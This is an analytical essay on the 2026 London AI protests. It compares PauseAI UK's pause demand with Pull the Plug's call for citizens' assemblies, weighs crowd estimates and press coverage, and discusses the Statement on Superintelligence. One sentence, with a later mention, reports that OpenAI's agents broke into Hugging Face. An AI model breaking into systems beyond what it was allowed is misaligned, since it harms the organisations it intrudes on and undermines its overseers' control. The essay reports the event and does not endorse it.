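On 28 February 2026 protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, organised the march with Pull the Plug and smaller groups. Pull the Plug was a few months old. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that its founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

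The two groups advertised the march separately. On its sign-up page, PauseAI warned of extinction and demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle". Each would promise to back a pause if every other company and country also paused and independent auditors checked that they had. Pull The Plug's sign-up form, *March Against The Machines* (2026), blames a few technology companies for stripping people's lives of creativity, security and connection. It asks the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then decide how Britain should use AI. The form doesn't mention a pause or extinction.

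In Berlin in 1988, groups signed a joint leaflet explaining how their grievances were connected. The London groups shared a date, a route and a stage. Their statement to the government put the two demands side by side, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

PauseAI chose a demand that is fairly easy to meet. It wants the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each to promise to pause once the other two do, and it says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has already agreed. But all three could make that promise and keep it without ever pausing, because none of them would have to go first. PauseAI presents the promise only as a first step towards a treaty.

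### Joseph Miller's reasons and a critic's objection

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, had noticed that most people in AI safety like broad coalition protests in theory but become uneasy when they have to work with a group that doesn't emphasise extinction. In an online discussion before the march, he explained that he had kept the two brands clearly distinct so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on future AI.

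The group's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives two further reasons. People who start to worry about advanced AI look for a group that works on it, so PauseAI expects to grow as the technology improves. Its name also states its main demand, which makes the demand harder to water down. PauseAI also talks about lost jobs and autonomous weapons, which it treats as important in themselves and as a step towards thinking about extinction. Engagious recommends a similar sequence of messages.

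One participant in the discussion objected that the movement's main problem is public understanding. People need to grasp that AI keeps improving, that the companies are trying to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to control such a system's motives, and that competition stops anyone from slowing down alone. Listeners tend to imagine a somewhat better chatbot instead. On this view, talking about present harms unrelated to the problem of control would be a distraction.

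The policies the critic thinks would help are drastic, such as a negotiated international pause with China, or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight AI chips. Politicians won't consider these unless they have a fairly accurate picture of the danger. The critic would have felt differently if good policies were ready and needed only a large enough coalition.

Miller reported that most people in the field he had talked to wanted to use other concerns about AI to build support for shared policy goals, though he admitted this evidence was only anecdotal. Whether this would work depends on the demand. A translator who fears for her job can press Sam Altman for a public promise as well as anyone. She would be less help in defending strict limits on chips to a minister who doesn't believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

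The discussion also covered Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies. One person expected them to be a disaster because much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that an assembly has only a few members, who are paid for their time and study the subject with experts before they decide.

### How many people came

The best estimate is that about 300 people marched. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300. Transformer gives about 300 at the peak and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, which includes an indoor assembly after the march. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claims "thousands", but no other account supports that.

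Nobody knows how many people each group brought to the march. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug were equally represented. A marcher who looked at online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. On these estimates, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 people.

PauseAI UK also says that attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months. By the summer of 2025, about eight months before the march, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. At that rate, PauseAI could have expected about 110 people (50 × 2^(8/7)) at a march of its own. The joint march was therefore much larger than PauseAI would probably have managed alone. But most of the extra people seem to have been Pull the Plug supporters, and there is little sign that the partnership attracted many more people to PauseAI's own cause.

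*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* suggests why. The organiser says that virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. If that is generally true, a partner group adds its members and their friends, whatever messages are on the placards. Groups could then keep separate messages without losing many marchers, as long as they march on the same day.

### What the march was about

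The speakers covered different subjects. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. The host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children. Many marchers told Transformer they were worried about data centres and water. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything".

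Some people on each side thought the other side had taken over. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and had come to ask for a pause. The marcher found a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", happily joined a chant about not wanting to die, and kept quiet when the crowd shouted "Stop the slop!" The marcher still liked PauseAI but would probably not go to another protest it organised with a group they disliked. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* makes the opposite complaint, about "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from speakers and organisers, and calls the protest the worst possible popular front.

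Press reports differed as well:

- rf-news' *London*, from a German left-wing site, reports that several hundred people wanted to stop the use of AI because of jobs, mass surveillance and military risks. Neither group had asked for that, and the report leaves out extinction.
- Real Media's *Pull the Plug* describes a call for regulation by people who oppose the unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations.
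- Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column in The Spectator, calls it an "anti-robot" march. He did hear the crowd chant that everyone would die if companies built "Big AI".
- Transformer treats the mixture as the story, and asks whether the organisers can hold such a coalition together.

The confusion is well documented, though mostly in small outlets and opinion pieces. The Independent, The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review also covered the march. The marcher who was worried about extinction called the MIT Technology Review report mixed.

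A volunteer's conversation on the march shows how the message could change without anyone planning it. According to Extinction Rebellion UK, a passer-by asked one of its volunteers what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare, surveillance and powerful systems that nobody properly governs. That seemed hard to explain to a stranger, so she began with data centres and the water that cools them. The passer-by was a lawyer worried about his own job.

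The volunteer also said the marchers were asking for a pause, by which she meant enough time for people to decide together what to build. PauseAI wants a pause on the most advanced systems until developers know how to make them safe. If the public quickly decided to build those systems, her pause could end while PauseAI's continued.

Much the same happened at the assembly after the march, where people sat in small groups to discuss their fears and possible remedies. At one table, three of the six people were mostly worried about extinction. In the summary for the room, extinction came first but was only one item in a long list. People at another table reported that the one thing they could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

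### When PauseAI marched alone

PauseAI UK led its own march to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, and reporters could easily tell what it was about. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) quotes a placard calling AI "an extinction threat". All three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about extinction.

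Marching alone did not obviously mean a smaller crowd. A News and Yeni Şafak both reported "hundreds" of people. Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ* cites an estimate of about 1,000 from the Russian state news agency TASS. PauseAI UK had wanted its next big protest to be at least twice the size of February's, which would have meant about 600 people.

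The comparison is a poor test of separate campaigning because the news had changed so much in between. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a joint march in November might have been larger still. Reporters would also have asked about extinction because of the same news. It is plausible that separate campaigns draw smaller crowds, but this is undocumented, at least for groups that can rely on alarming news.

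Pull the Plug planned its own march for 5 December, starting from the BBC's headquarters, close to where PauseAI's march had begun two weeks earlier. Its sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against the Machines*, lets people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but anyone marching because they fear human extinction would have to tick "Other".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

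Groups can also share a demand instead of a march. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists in the field agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". A short introduction lists possible harms, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and extinction, without ranking them.

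The signatories had little else in common. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking US military officer. In Benford and Snow's terms, the statement has a prognosis but almost no diagnosis, so Bannon didn't have to agree with Rice about who was to blame, and neither had to accept Hinton's reasons for fearing extinction.

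This reverses what happened to the ecology groups in West Berlin, whose remedy was left out even though they shared a diagnosis with their partners. The Statement on Superintelligence can't lose its catastrophe-specific demand, a ban on superintelligence, because that is its only demand. The same ban later went into *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, where it has to compete for attention with demands about children, privacy and monopolies.

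The statement does less well at bringing people into a campaign. Its well-known signatories are individuals, and most have no union or church whose members they can ask to campaign. It also offers nothing to people whose complaint is about existing AI. If the illustrators in London signed it, their pictures would still be in the training data of today's image generators.

Some campaigners prefer a narrow demand. In *Stop AI march*, Sloan says he marched with the group Stop the AI Race because he admired its one demand, that the head of every major lab promise to pause if the others credibly did. He liked that it was an actual objective the companies could conceivably meet. He is only one writer, but his example suggests that adding causes to a march can also keep people away.

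### Public consent as a shared demand

The ban could not be lifted without public buy-in, so voters could keep it in place even after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe. This gives people who fear for their jobs rather than their lives a reason to support it. The ban would also continue if voters were enthusiastic but scientists had not agreed that superintelligence was safe.

Both London groups also complain about a lack of consent. A spokesperson for Pull the Plug said politicians were giving AI the power to change lives and hurt children, and "we didn't get any say in it". Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, which excerpts a 2024 Wired report, quotes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as saying that the injustice that drives her is "the lack of consent". She also says that campaigners for a pause don't have to choose which harm matters most, because only a pause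 addresses all of them. This claims too much, since a pause on new models would leave today's chatbots and surveillance systems running.

The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". A poll would be a quick way to measure it, but people's answers depend on the wording. A vote in a legislature would be more formal, though companies can lobby legislators. Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies are another possible measure, and the group has stopped waiting for the government to set them up. After its December march, it planned to discuss the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

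An assembly could also vote to go ahead. If its decision were binding and public consent were the only condition, a country could knowingly permit a system that most scientists thought might kill everyone. People who fear extinction therefore need the scientific condition as well. They also have to consider people abroad, since a British assembly can't accept the risk on behalf of Brazilians. PauseAI's plan for an international agency addresses this by letting any sufficiently large group of countries veto the use of a superhuman system.

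### Warnings from inside the industry

Some people raise catastrophic risk without a coalition or a broad frame, as AI company employees did in their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Because they work on the systems concerned, employees can say things about catastrophe that would sound far-fetched from a parents' association. They don't need a message that also covers electricity bills, since they aren't trying to recruit people who care about those bills. But such a letter gives a union or a church no particular role.

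A narrow warning can still attract many people. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the breach of Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of sign-ups to the British campaign within days. The larger figure may include everyone who joined a mailing list, and the volunteer figure is a better guide to how many people might work for the campaign.

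Pull the Plug gained from the same news. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined it after a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risk, first over the breach and then over Coxon's resignation. She later filmed two other members disrupting a technology industry dinner. The group's material was about present harms, so people evidently don't always join the organisation whose message matches their fear. Miller found something similar outside a London underground station, where people who stopped to talk to PauseAI were worried about schools and sloppy office work. Those who brought up "killing everyone" were mostly young.

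### What partners get from each other

Keeping separate messages also lets a group disown what its partner does. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, uses direct action. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive" and thinks they would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. He would find it hard to be so blunt if the two groups shared a name and budget.

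Outsiders don't always distinguish between campaign groups. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, and the suspect had used PauseAI's online chat server. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the attack brought scrutiny to both PauseAI and Stop AI, a different group with a similar name that had taken direct action against OpenAI. Both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member.

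Partners may also leave if they see little done about their own concerns. PauseAI demanded nothing about copyright or data centres in February, and Pull the Plug's form did nothing to advance a pause. Two marchers wrote about their annoyance at this, but there is no evidence that either organisation felt cheated. Miller's group called the march a great success, and Lurken told Transformer that people could talk about present harms and future dangers without treating them as rival causes. The groups led separate marches that winter, but neither has publicly said that a quarrel was the reason.

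PauseAI UK is now gathering organisations behind an AI liability bill, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Depending on how Parliament wrote the bill, parents or illustrators might use it against a company that had harmed them, whatever they thought about superintelligence. PauseAI wants the bill because it would make developers more careful, and can support it without changing its name or giving up its demand for a pause.
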